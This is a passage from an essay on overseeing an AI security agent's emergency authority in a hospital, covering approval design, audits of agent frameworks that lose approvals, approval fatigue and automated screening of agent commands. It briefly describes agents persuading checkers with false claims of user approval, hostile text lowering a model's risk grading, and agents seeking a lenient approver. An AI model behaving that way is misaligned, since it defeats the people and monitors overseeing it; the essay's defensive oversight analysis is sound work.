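The host program should send its log to a separate machine where the agent can't edit or delete entries. The log should record the evidence behind each of the five conditions, the exact command, every call to an approver and every answer. If the agent kept the log itself, a fault or an intruder that corrupted the agent could also corrupt the log.

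The host program should also be responsible for the undo, using a credential that remains valid after the agent's authority ends. After the program removes the firewall rule, someone still has to check that each ward can reach its prescriptions, and nurses have to enter the doses they recorded on paper while the server was offline.

A rehearsal of the undo may do more good than a shorter deadline. In the earlier example, a wrong disconnection cost £400,000. Suppose that figure assumes four hours offline and that the harm builds up evenly. If the host program reverses the disconnection after 15 minutes, the harm falls to £25,000. But if the undo fails one time in five, and the server then stays offline for the full four hours, the average is

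0.8 × £25,000 + 0.2 × £400,000 = £100,000

Cutting the deadline to ten minutes would lower that average by only about £6,700, whereas halving the failure rate would lower it by £37,500. In practice, the harm won't build up evenly, because reconnection can't make up for a missed dose. The hospital should therefore not accept weaker evidence of an intrusion just because it has a good way to reverse the action.

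### When nobody answers

If nobody answers the agent's request for approval, it may not disconnect the server unless the emergency test is met, in which case it may act once. If nobody answers between the disconnection and the deadline, the permission lapses, and the hospital has to decide in advance what state the server should then be in.

Reconnecting the server fully may let the intruder in, but leaving it offline would turn a 15-minute permission into an indefinite one. FISA deals with a similar problem when a foreign target under lawful surveillance abroad turns out to have entered the United States. An intelligence agency may continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours if stopping would threaten someone's life, but its head must promptly notify the Attorney General and request emergency authority.

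A reasonable default is to reopen the prescribing server only to ward terminals that show no sign of intrusion. This is a holding action, so it needs its own standing authority and time limit. Most doctors could prescribe again, while the host program would keep phoning people and add the on-call director to its call list. However, the intruder might control a terminal that looks clean. Doctors, pharmacists and security staff should weigh that risk together when they approve the plan, since an engineer choosing a timeout setting would probably not know how an hour without prescriptions affects a ward.

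The right default differs between actions. An isolated workstation can stay isolated until morning, and a request to wipe the server can simply wait.

If the manager answers after the deadline, the host program should show them the server's current state and ask for a new decision. By then the server is already partly open again, so confirming the disconnection would mean disconnecting it a second time.

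### Approvals that get lost and refusals that don't stop anything

All this depends on software carrying out people's decisions, and an audit in November 2026 found that some widely available software does not. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rejected actions stopped and approved actions were completed, using the resulting business records instead of trusting the agent's own account.

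Deng and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same 100 retail cases, running each case once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions happened, and the models completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In one failure, a model cancelled one order and then asked again about a second cancellation that the user had already approved.

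In 72 further runs with pressures such as an urgent shipment, no model carried out the rejected action. Models did much worse in the experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, but those models faced a general prohibition while the permitted tool kept failing, not a person who had just refused a specific action.

The larger failures came from the software around the models:

- CrewAI, a framework for building agents, lost 336 of 672 approved actions. It recorded the approval but, after pausing where parallel branches of work met or where the workflow chose a route, did not go back to the approved step. It stopped all 672 rejected actions, and a repair to its scheduling completed all 672 approved ones.
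- Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single combined reply. It lost neither when they arrived separately.
- In Agno, another framework, a user withdrew approval for one bank transfer and approved a different one. The old transfer still went through in all 12 runs that tested this after an initial approval. In another 12 runs, a transfer that was approved only if a reserve remained went through after another payment had used up the reserve.
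- In n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, 4 of 59 public workflows carried out the action after the user pressed Reject. Three never checked which button the user had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the status as "Approved".

These figures don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal faults and the CrewAI total comes from repeated variations on 42 tasks. But each fault is reproducible. All four n8n workflows also had a visible approval step, so a manager who only looked at the screen would have thought the control was working.

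Either kind of fault could be dangerous under provisional authority. If the host program lost the duty manager's confirmation, it would reopen the server at the deadline while the intruder was still active. If it lost a refusal, the wards would stay cut off from a healthy server.

### A paired test

Deng and colleagues used two trivial programs to confirm that an agent that never acts will pass a test containing only rejections, and that one that always acts, even when refused, will pass a test containing only approvals. The hospital should therefore run every test twice from the same saved state, changing only whether the action is approved or rejected.

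The hospital would first test expedited approval on a copy of its network. Each of two runs starts with the server connected and a request to disconnect it pending. The hospital approves the request in one run and rejects it in the other. A ward terminal must lose access to the server after the approval and keep it after the rejection. The tester should check this by trying to open a prescription on the terminal, because a log entry that reads "disconnected" may be wrong.

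Each run of the provisional authority test starts with the server disconnected and the 15-minute clock running. In the first run, the manager confirms, and the server must still be offline at minute 16. In the second, the manager refuses, and every ward must be able to prescribe again within the time the plan allows. In the third, the manager doesn't answer, and the server should end up open only to the approved terminals. Deng and colleagues excluded outcomes decided by a timeout from their failure counts, so their results don't cover this last case.

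The faults they found suggest which conditions to vary. The tester could restart the host program between the decision and the action, approve two actions in one reply, or approve an action and then withdraw the approval. The tester could also change the facts after approval, perhaps by adding the suspicious traffic to the maintenance calendar. This is likely to reveal more than repeating one easy case, because CrewAI's fault appeared only after particular kinds of pause. The hospital should repeat the whole set of tests whenever it updates the framework, even if the language model stays the same.

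### Fifteen minutes at the hospital

Suppose the agent is watching the network on a night when no security engineer is on shift. The hospital gives the duty manager and the deputy four minutes to answer before the agent may act alone. After a disconnection, they have 15 minutes to ratify it.

- **03:00.** A network sensor detects an administrator's account in use on a ward terminal while its owner is off duty. The host program rings the manager and the deputy. The agent collects logs and warns the wards to print their current prescriptions.
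- **03:01.** Under its standing authority, the agent isolates that terminal and restricts the server to the remaining ward terminals.
- **03:03.** The account appears on two more ward terminals, so the restriction will not keep the intruder out. Someone also tries to log in to the decoy administrator account, which a separate system monitors. The maintenance calendar is empty.
- **03:04.** Nobody has answered. The host program finds that all five conditions hold, schedules a reversal for 03:19 and releases the credential. The agent disconnects the server.
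- **03:05.** The host program checks that no ward can reach the server, and sends a report to both managers and the nurse in charge of each ward.
- **03:11.** The duty manager calls back. The screen shows the evidence, the time left and three choices: keep the server offline, open it to clean ward terminals only, or reconnect it fully.

In one version of the scenario, the intrusion is real. In the other, the "intruder" is a security firm that the hospital hired to test its defences. The firm's visit was secret, so it was not on the calendar.

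| Time | The manager confirms | The manager refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 03:12 | The on-call pharmacist reports that two wards have drugs due at 03:45 and have printed charts | The manager recognises the firm's name in the evidence and rings its emergency number |
| 03:14 | The manager keeps the server offline until 04:00. The host program replaces the 03:19 reversal with one at 04:00 | The firm confirms the test. The manager refuses to ratify and orders full reconnection. The host program cancels the agent's emergency authority and starts the undo |
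| 03:15 | The agent continues to collect logs but may not wipe the server | The server is back online after 11 minutes |
| 03:20 | The host program checks that the server is still offline, in case it lost the confirmation | A nurse on each ward has opened a prescription successfully. Staff start entering doses from paper |
| 03:35 | A technician has disabled the stolen account and isolated the other two terminals | The manager releases the terminal that the agent isolated |
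| 03:40 | The manager opens the server to clean ward terminals, after 36 minutes offline | The manager has the agent's copies of staff emails deleted and keeps the log |

The disconnection remains authorised despite the refusal, because the test was met at 03:04. The refusal does bar the agent from disconnecting the server again on the same evidence. It does not affect the terminal's isolation, because the agent acted there under a different permission, and the manager must decide on that separately. At the even rate assumed earlier, the 11 minutes cost about £18,000. The hospital could avoid a repeat by entering secret tests in a part of the calendar that the host program can read but the agent cannot.

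If the manager had not called back, the host program would have opened the server at 03:19 to ward terminals with no sign of intrusion and left the two suspect terminals blocked. With a real intruder still holding an administrator's password, that would have been risky. Adding a second deputy to the call list would be an easy way to make this situation rarer.

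## Making deliberate approval more than a formality

Wiping and rebuilding the prescribing server can wait for a full review. But the review protects the hospital only if the approvers examine the request and can realistically refuse it. A tired manager who sees a one-line prompt may approve a wipe as quickly as they would approve a log search.

### What the request should contain

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, the data behind it or the likely consequences. It recommends highlighting the facts that matter most to the decision, rather than presenting raw logs, and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

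The request also has to define the action precisely. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the task, the time and session, and the origin of the information behind it. A request to "wipe the server" specifies only the operation and its target.

Suppose an intruder has reached the prescribing server. Staff have taken it offline, and the wards are prescribing from a spare server that holds a copy of the database from midnight. The agent asks to wipe the original. A useful request might contain the following:

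| Part of the request | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Exact action | Erase both disks of the prescribing server, install a named system image and load the midnight copy of the database |
| Evidence | Fact: a scan found an unknown program on the server. Inference: the intruder installed it at about 03:00. Links to both logs |
| Alternatives | Remove only the unknown program; fit new disks and store the old ones; stay on the spare server for another day |
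| Permanent losses | Prescriptions written between midnight and 03:04, and traces of how the intruder got in |
| Means of undoing it | A full copy of both disks, which a technician has opened successfully on another machine |
| Time and refusal | Decision due by 17:00. After a refusal, the server stays offline and intact, and the wards stay on the spare |

In this case the alternatives may matter most. Fitting new disks and storing the old ones would achieve nearly everything a wipe does without destroying any data, for perhaps a few hundred pounds. The agent may not suggest this because it can erase disks but not buy them, so a technician should check the list of alternatives before it goes to the approvers.

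The approvers have time to refuse a wipe because the wards can prescribe through the spare server. Without it, the wards would have to prescribe on paper for as long as the review lasted, and the pressure to approve would grow. The earlier estimate that delaying a wipe does little harm therefore holds only if the wards have another way to prescribe.

AWS would also show reviewers the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some reason for caution about this. It describes an automated checker for the company's programming agent that doesn't see the agent's messages, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. When Anthropic tried including those messages and the results of tool calls, the checker performed worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. People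 may be harder to mislead than the checker, but the hospital could easily show approvers the evidence first and the agent's argument second.

### One version of the plan, and two approvers

An approval should apply to one version of the plan. When the approvers agree, the host program can calculate a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if even one character of the plan changes. Just before erasing anything, the program calculates the hash again and stops if the two hashes differ. This check only works if the plan is specific. If the plan tells the agent to install "the latest image", someone could replace the image without changing the plan, so the plan should list a hash for each file it uses.

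As with a disconnection, the approval should also lapse if the facts change, for example if the technician's copy of the disks becomes unreadable.

AWS would put similar limits on standing permissions, tying each one to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or requiring periodic reconfirmation. A wipe should never have a standing permission, because the evidence and the data at risk will differ each time.

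AWS also suggests more than one reviewer for high-risk operations. If two people each catch 70% of faulty requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. If the second person mostly trusts the first and catches only 20% of what the first misses, the total is 76%. Two approvers would also refuse about 4% of sound requests, compared with 2% for one, but those extra refusals do little harm when the wards have a spare server.

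The hospital can make the approvers less likely to make the same mistakes by choosing people with different knowledge. The head of security could judge whether the server needs rebuilding, and the chief pharmacist could judge whether the wards can manage without the prescriptions written after midnight. Neither should be the person who proposed the wipe, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

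Approvers also need advice from someone with no stake in the request. Britain's Judicial Commissioners, for example, can consult their office's lawyers and inspectors, as well as a panel of technology experts. The hospital could ask a database specialist from outside the incident team, who would have no vote, to test the copy and report to both approvers.

### Three minutes per warrant

American search warrants offer a large test of whether prior approval involves real examination. Police in Utah apply through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides, to the second. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study about 33,500 applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

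Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and more than one in ten reviews took a minute or less. These times are upper limits, because a judge may open an application and then do something else.

Judges did not spend noticeably more time reviewing longer applications. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. After adjustment for factors such as the type of warrant and the judge's background, 600 extra words were associated with about one extra minute of review. A substantial share of applications were approved too quickly for a judge to have finished reading them, even at 650 words a minute, nearly three times the usual adult speed.

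Judges can reasonably skip standard wording, but removing it from the analysis did not change the main results much. The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved applications and found several with very thin grounds. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application containing nearly 2,700 words arguing for a night-time entry without knocking. Another took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" without noticing that the warrant identified neither an owner nor a place, and so on its face covered anyone's rose gold iPhone.

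Judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny an application and 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve one. In principle a denial could be quicker, since one missing element is enough to justify it. De Figueiredo and colleagues take the difference as a sign that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. That seems likely, though a judge who denies an application must also give a reason, which takes time.

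In one district, the slowest judge typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Several officers said they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. An agent, or an engineer in a hurry, could also wait for a more favourable approver, so the hospital's host program should choose the approvers and send a revised request back to whoever refused the first one.

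The study cannot show how many approvals were wrong, because the researchers had no text for the denied applications and no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the Utah Judiciary also disputes the findings, saying that the data contain inaccuracies the researchers declined to correct and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

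Part of this disagreement is about which average to use. The study's mean was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. A few very long reviews raise a mean but barely affect a median, so a mean of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of about three. The claim about inaccurate data is harder to assess because the Judiciary's statement doesn't specify the errors.

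### What a low refusal rate can mean

British judges refuse even fewer applications. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 13 refusals by Judicial Commissioners that year, or about one in 550 of the roughly 7,200 applications they considered of the kinds for which it counts refusals. The count of refusals does not include the judges' requests for clarification. They sought clarification from outside their office in 93 cases, and in most of those the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application so that the judge could approve it.

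Figures for communications data, such as records of who called whom, show the difference more clearly. Specialist staff, rather than judges, decide most of these applications. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected only 65 applications, but returned 29,129 for the applicant to rework. Rejections alone may overstate any decline in scrutiny since 2020. They fell from 244 to 65 even though applications rose by 45%, but the share returned for rework fell much less, from 10.6% to 9.1%.

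Not every return reflects a serious concern. About 30% of the reasons staff gave in 2024 were that the applicant had not shown the request to be necessary or proportionate. Another 20% concerned dates, times or a box wrongly ticked or left blank.

A low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether applications are good or review is weak. If reviewers refuse two requests in every thousand, perhaps only two were faulty and they caught both, or perhaps a hundred were faulty and they missed 98. The rate would also be low if applicants had learned what reviewers refuse and stopped asking for it, in which case the review is working well.

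The planted requests suggested earlier for measuring the catch rate can distinguish between these explanations. The hospital could submit plans that list the wrong disk or rely on an untested copy, and count how many the approvers catch. The host program must ensure that approving a planted request has no effect. Approvers should know that tests happen but not when. Real wipes will be rare, so most planted requests will have to come during exercises.

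A 40-second approval of a ten-page plan shows that nobody read it, but a 40-minute approval doesn't show that anyone did, because the approver may have been doing something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would help, since it would make officers wait longer without making judges read more. They prefer random audits, in which other judges examine a sample of decisions.

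The hospital should also count the questions approvers ask and the changes they make to plans. These counts are good signs of engagement as long as nobody sets a target for them. With a target, approvers might send plans back for trivial corrections just to meet it.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve actions by software agents face many more requests than Utah's judges do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most prompts concern routine commands, so this figure, like a low refusal rate, doesn't show whether people review requests carefully.

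Anthropic therefore ran a test with planted requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

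The decline suggests fatigue, but even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a hospital manager deciding about a live server would probably take more care. Still, until the hospital has measured its own catch rate, this result makes the 70% assumed in its calculations look optimistic.

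Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections surely reflect a programmer's preference for another design rather than concern about danger. But the rate suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole than with a single command in the middle of a task. This is a reason to ask the hospital's approvers once about the whole rebuild, instead of at each of its 30 steps.

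Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission prompts or had turned off prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the figure was above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed. This can work well for programming, where people can usually restore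 an earlier version of the code, but it would not work for wiping a disk, because interrupting the wipe halfway leaves the disk half-erased.

### Screening requests before people see them

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated screening the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. A language-model classifier checks most commands that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

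Anthropic describes two stages of screening. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first has flagged, and can overrule it. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Set of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
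| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces needless blocking but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

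In the later test, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands shown to the testers. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of these, about 5%. Adding an ordinary permission prompt after the classifier would therefore have raised the total caught from 89% to just under 90%. The overlap in missed commands also shows why it is unsafe to assume that two checks make unrelated mistakes.

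Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own product, and all these tests concern programming. Even so, it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Wiping the prescribing server is clearly such a change, so the hospital should use screening in addition to the two approvers, never in place of them. For wipes, the hospital could use only the stricter first stage, since a few false objections matter little when requests are rare.

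Requests should go through simple rules before any language model. AWS warns that hostile text in a request could cause a model to grade it as low-risk, and recommends that fixed rules ultimately determine how much approval an action needs. For the wipe, the host program can check that the server is offline, that someone has tested the copy of the disks and that the request is complete. If any check fails, the program should return the request without sending it to the approvers.

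If a request passes the screening, the approvers should see only the request, its evidence and any objections the screening raised. They should not see a green tick, because it might encourage them to rely on the screening.

### Faster approval and fewer emergencies

When ordinary approval is faster, fewer cases are true emergencies, as the 2013 drunk-driving ruling illustrated. Utah's highest court had upheld an emergency blood test without a warrant, and the state introduced electronic warrants afterwards, in 2008. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that the emergency would probably not have existed without the slow process of applying in person. By 2018, at least 45 states used electronic warrants in some form.

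Pearl (2023), in *On Warrants & Waiting*, notes that legal scholars almost uniformly praised the new electronic warrant systems, hoping police would seek more warrants and rely less on exceptions. But Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* makes a serious case that the inconvenience of going to a judge was useful because it discouraged officers from applying unless they were confident of their grounds.

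The Utah figures are consistent with both views. Warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, but the researchers suspect that more digital evidence and new legal requirements contributed to the rise, along with easier filing. The data don't cover searches without a warrant, so they can't show whether those became rarer.

There is also little sign that electronic filing made judges hurry. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings and found that they lasted a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds. So few cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that cursory review long predates electronic filing.

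The hospital can estimate how much accuracy a faster review of a disconnection can lose and still be worthwhile. On the earlier figures, if one request in 20 is wrong, a six-minute review that catches 70% of wrong requests is worth about £700 more than no review, and so is a three-minute review that catches 42%. If the three-minute review catches less than 38%, the hospital would do better on average to let the agent act immediately. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the three-minute review would save £2,720 in errors and cost £7,600.

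A shorter review is therefore worth having if the duty manager still gives the decision as much attention. Ringing two people at once, preparing the evidence automatically and approving the plan in advance all save minutes without reducing that attention. Replacing the phone call with an "Approve" button might save another minute, but it would also remove the manager's chance to question someone.

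An engineer who is on shift should make the case to the manager by phone, which also keeps a little of the inconvenience that discourages weak requests. When nobody is on shift, the manager could choose from the defined actions and enter the main reason for the choice, which takes a few seconds and is harder to do without thinking. Planting flawed requests in night-time exercises would show whether the manager still catches enough errors at that speed.

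## Reviewing urgent actions afterwards

When the hospital's agent disconnects the prescribing server before anyone has answered, the full review has to come afterwards. Its four purposes are to confirm or end the action, repair any harm, hold people to account, and improve the rules. A single inquiry would serve some of these purposes badly, because the server can't stay offline until the inquiry finishes, and staff who expect blame are less likely to volunteer what went wrong.

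The four jobs can also lead to different conclusions about the same event. The manager was right to end the disconnection on the night of the secret security test, even though nobody had broken a rule. Nurses still had to find out whether any patient had received a drug late, and the hospital had to change how it recorded such tests.

| Job | Who does it | How soon | Record they need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
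| Confirm or end the action | Duty manager or deputy | By the ratification deadline | Current evidence and the server's present state |
| Repair harm | Ward nurses and the on-call pharmacist, with one named person in charge | From the moment of disconnection, with a full check the same day | Paper charts, late or missed doses, accounts still blocked |
| Hold people to account | A manager from outside the security team who took no part | First finding within a week | The log as it stood when the agent acted, then interviews |
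| Improve the rules | The doctors, pharmacists and engineers who approved the plan | Urgent fixes within days, the rest within a month | Every urgent use, and cases where the agent did not act |

The times are suggestions, and a small hospital may need longer. Having different people ratify the action and review fault matters more, because a duty manager who ratified the disconnection and then reviewed who was at fault would be judging their own decision.

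Reviewers also need the right to see the record. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which carried out 393 inspections in 2024, relies partly on public authorities to report their own errors. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first refusal by any authority, and released them only in September 2024 after the Commissioner challenged the decision. The hospital's reviewers should be able to read the host program's log without asking the security team for it.

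### Judging the decision without its outcome

A reviewer usually knows how the incident ended, which can distort their view of what the agent or manager should have known. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment about a historical conflict with four possible outcomes. The researchers gave each of four groups a different outcome as the true one, and told a fifth group nothing. Each of the four groups rated the outcome it was given as substantially more probable than the other groups did.

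American judges face this problem when they assess probable cause after a search, already knowing what the police found, rather than beforehand on a warrant application. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) report three experiments in which 900 state and federal judges ruled on hypothetical cases, with or without knowing what the search had found. They ruled similarly either way, although knowing the outcome seemed to distort their estimates of what the search was likely to find.

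Other experiments did find hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises one in which judges considered negligence in a criminal case. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often. *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024) reports that people were more likely to see probable cause for a warrantless vehicle search when they knew its result.

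The two groups of judges may have differed because probable cause has a long line of precedents, which a judge can apply to the facts without relying on a feeling about how likely the result was. Negligence depends on whether someone should have foreseen the harm, and hindsight distorts that judgement. If so, a reviewer who checks the five conditions of the emergency test will be less biased than one who asks whether the disconnection was "reasonable". But this may not apply to hospital managers, who are not judges, or to decisions by software, which none of these experiments involved.

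The hospital doesn't need to settle the question, because hiding the outcome from the reviewer is easy. The host program can show the reviewer only the log entries up to 03:04, when the agent acted. The reviewer records a finding on each condition and then opens the rest of the log. If the whole hospital is talking about the incident, hiding the outcome is harder, and a reviewer from another hospital group could make the first finding.

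The reviewer should still look at the outcome eventually. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision. Suppose that 5% of urgent uses are misgraded, meaning they were not really urgent, and that 5% of correctly graded uses and 25% of misgraded ones turn out to be false alarms. A false alarm then multiplies the odds of misgrading by five, raising the probability from 5% to about 21%. That is a good reason to look at the case again, but nearly four in five false alarms would still have come from sound decisions.

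### Announcing the review beforehand

People may also decide differently if they know a review will follow. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock surveyed the research on this in 1999. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites their survey to warn that accountability is "no panacea" and that its effects depend on the type of accountability and the type of judgement.

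In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In some of his experiments, people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression.

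The hospital can meet these conditions fairly easily. It can tell duty managers in advance that someone will review every disconnection, and choose the reviewer at random from a panel of respected doctors, pharmacists and engineers. A manager who doesn't know who the reviewer will be can't tailor the decision to that person's opinions. The announcement can still help a manager who rings back at 03:11, after the agent has acted, because the manager has not yet decided anything. It would help less if that manager had argued for giving the agent its emergency authority, and so had an earlier decision to defend.

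This research is about human judgement, so it supports announcing reviews to managers and engineers but offers little evidence about announcing them to an agent. Telling the agent that a reviewer will examine its actions might make it more careful, or might only make it write longer justifications. The hospital could find out by running the same simulated intrusions with and without this notice in the agent's instructions, and comparing how often the agent's requests meet the emergency test.

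### Review that nobody carries out

The pressure to examine an action falls once it is over. Evidence from programming and from American regulation shows how often people review actions afterwards when nothing forces them to.

The developers of Apache, a widely used web server, have reviewed changes both before and after making them. InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007) quotes the project's definitions. Under "review-then-commit", a change enters the shared code only after at least three votes in favour and no veto. Under "commit-then-review", developers make changes at will and others may veto them afterwards. The project moved to later review because delay was doing too much harm. A project slide, *Commit-then-Review 1998*, lists the problems behind the move, including fragmentation of the main developers' time and a mismatch between when people reviewed and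 when they worked.

In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) measured both kinds of review using the email and code archives of six projects. Apache's archive covered about 32,000 changes to the shared code from 1996 to 2005, and around 8% of them drew a reply. By custom, developers reply only if they have something to add, so a reply usually means that someone has seen a possible problem.

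Later review was quick, with a median first reply between 1.9 and 4 hours after the change, depending on the project. Only 2–3% of problems were found after more than a week. The number of later reviews rose and fell with the number of changes (a correlation of 0.80), although one Apache developer had feared that the policy would become "commit-then-whatever".

Reviews done after a change also seem to have been somewhat less thorough. Rigby and colleagues found that reviewers at Apache raised about 26% fewer issues when they reviewed a change after it was made rather than before, adjusting for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of everyone involved. This doesn't prove that they missed more faults, because an "issue" could be just a question, and only trusted developers could make changes before review, so there may have been less to find.

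The study also left out changes that drew no reply, because silence could mean either that someone had read and accepted the change or that nobody had opened it. The hospital would have the same problem if its reviewers wrote only when they found a fault. Each review should therefore end in a signed finding, even when the reviewer finds no fault.

The Apache evidence applies best to small, reversible steps such as isolating a workstation, because developers can usually undo a bad change with little harm. Reviewing also fell to a few people, with the most active reviewers taking part in 72% of Apache's later reviews. If the hospital similarly relies on one or two enthusiasts, its reviews may stop when they leave.

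American regulation is a less encouraging example. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and answer the public's comments before the rule takes effect. It may skip this step for "good cause", including emergencies, and it often then invites comments on a rule that is already in force. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened next.

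From a random sample of 1,338 rules published between 2003 and 2010, the auditors picked out 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. A major rule is typically one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. Agencies had invited comments on 77 of the 123. By the end of June 2012:

- Agencies had published no follow-up to 26 of the 77, about a third. The public had commented on at least 15 of these. One of them, which defined a pre-existing medical condition for health insurance, had drawn 4,627 comments.
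- Agencies had followed up on the other 51, and had changed the text of 31 of them, most often because of the comments.

So later review often improved a rule, but many rules never received it. The 61% rate of change can't simply be applied to the neglected rules, since agencies may have followed up where they already knew something was wrong. Some of the rules were also less than two years old when auditors checked. Agencies may also use comments without answering them publicly. Officials told GAO that comments on the health insurance rule had informed later guidance.

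GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond. The office objected that the timing and extent of a response should depend on the rule and the agency's resources. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

An agency that ignored comments kept its rule, so it had little reason to hurry. The hospital can reverse that incentive by making the agent's emergency authority depend on the review. If nobody signs the finding on one disconnection within, say, a month, the agent may not carry out another until somebody does. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office makes a similar link for undercover officers. Each time an authority wants to renew a long deployment, the office inspects the operation and writes a report, and a judge must approve the renewal. This takes staff time, and such renewals rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024,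 while the office's funding was due to fall.

Ward staff who report a problem should also get a written reply. If a nurse reports that the paper charts were missing a page, for example, the group that revises the plan should tell the nurse what it changed or why it changed nothing.

### When review deters justified action

Review can also do harm by making people hesitate. People in Britain debated this recently after Martyn Blake, a Metropolitan Police firearms officer, shot and killed Chris Kaba in south London in September 2022. When prosecutors charged Blake with murder a year later, firearms officers in the force put down their weapons in protest. Blake was acquitted in October 2024, but still faced a misconduct hearing.

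The government asked Tim Godwin, a former senior police officer, and Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, to review the rules. They concluded that the legal framework had created confusion, inconsistency and "a chilling effect on police morale", particularly among firearms officers, according to the Home Secretary's statement (UK Parliament, 2025). In *Commissioner responds to Rapid Accountability Review on use of force*, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner made a related complaint that people judge officers' split-second decisions with frame-by-frame hindsight.

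The main reform concerns mistaken beliefs. If an officer used force because they honestly but unreasonably believed that a man was reaching for a gun, this was a breach of professional standards under the old misconduct test, which came from civil law. Under the new test, taken from criminal law and in force since 30 June 2026, it is not a breach, provided that the force was proportionate to the danger as the officer saw it. *Police misconduct and use of force*, a guide by the law firm Weightmans, adds that the standard of proof has not changed, and that a panel is unlikely to accept that a highly implausible belief was honest.

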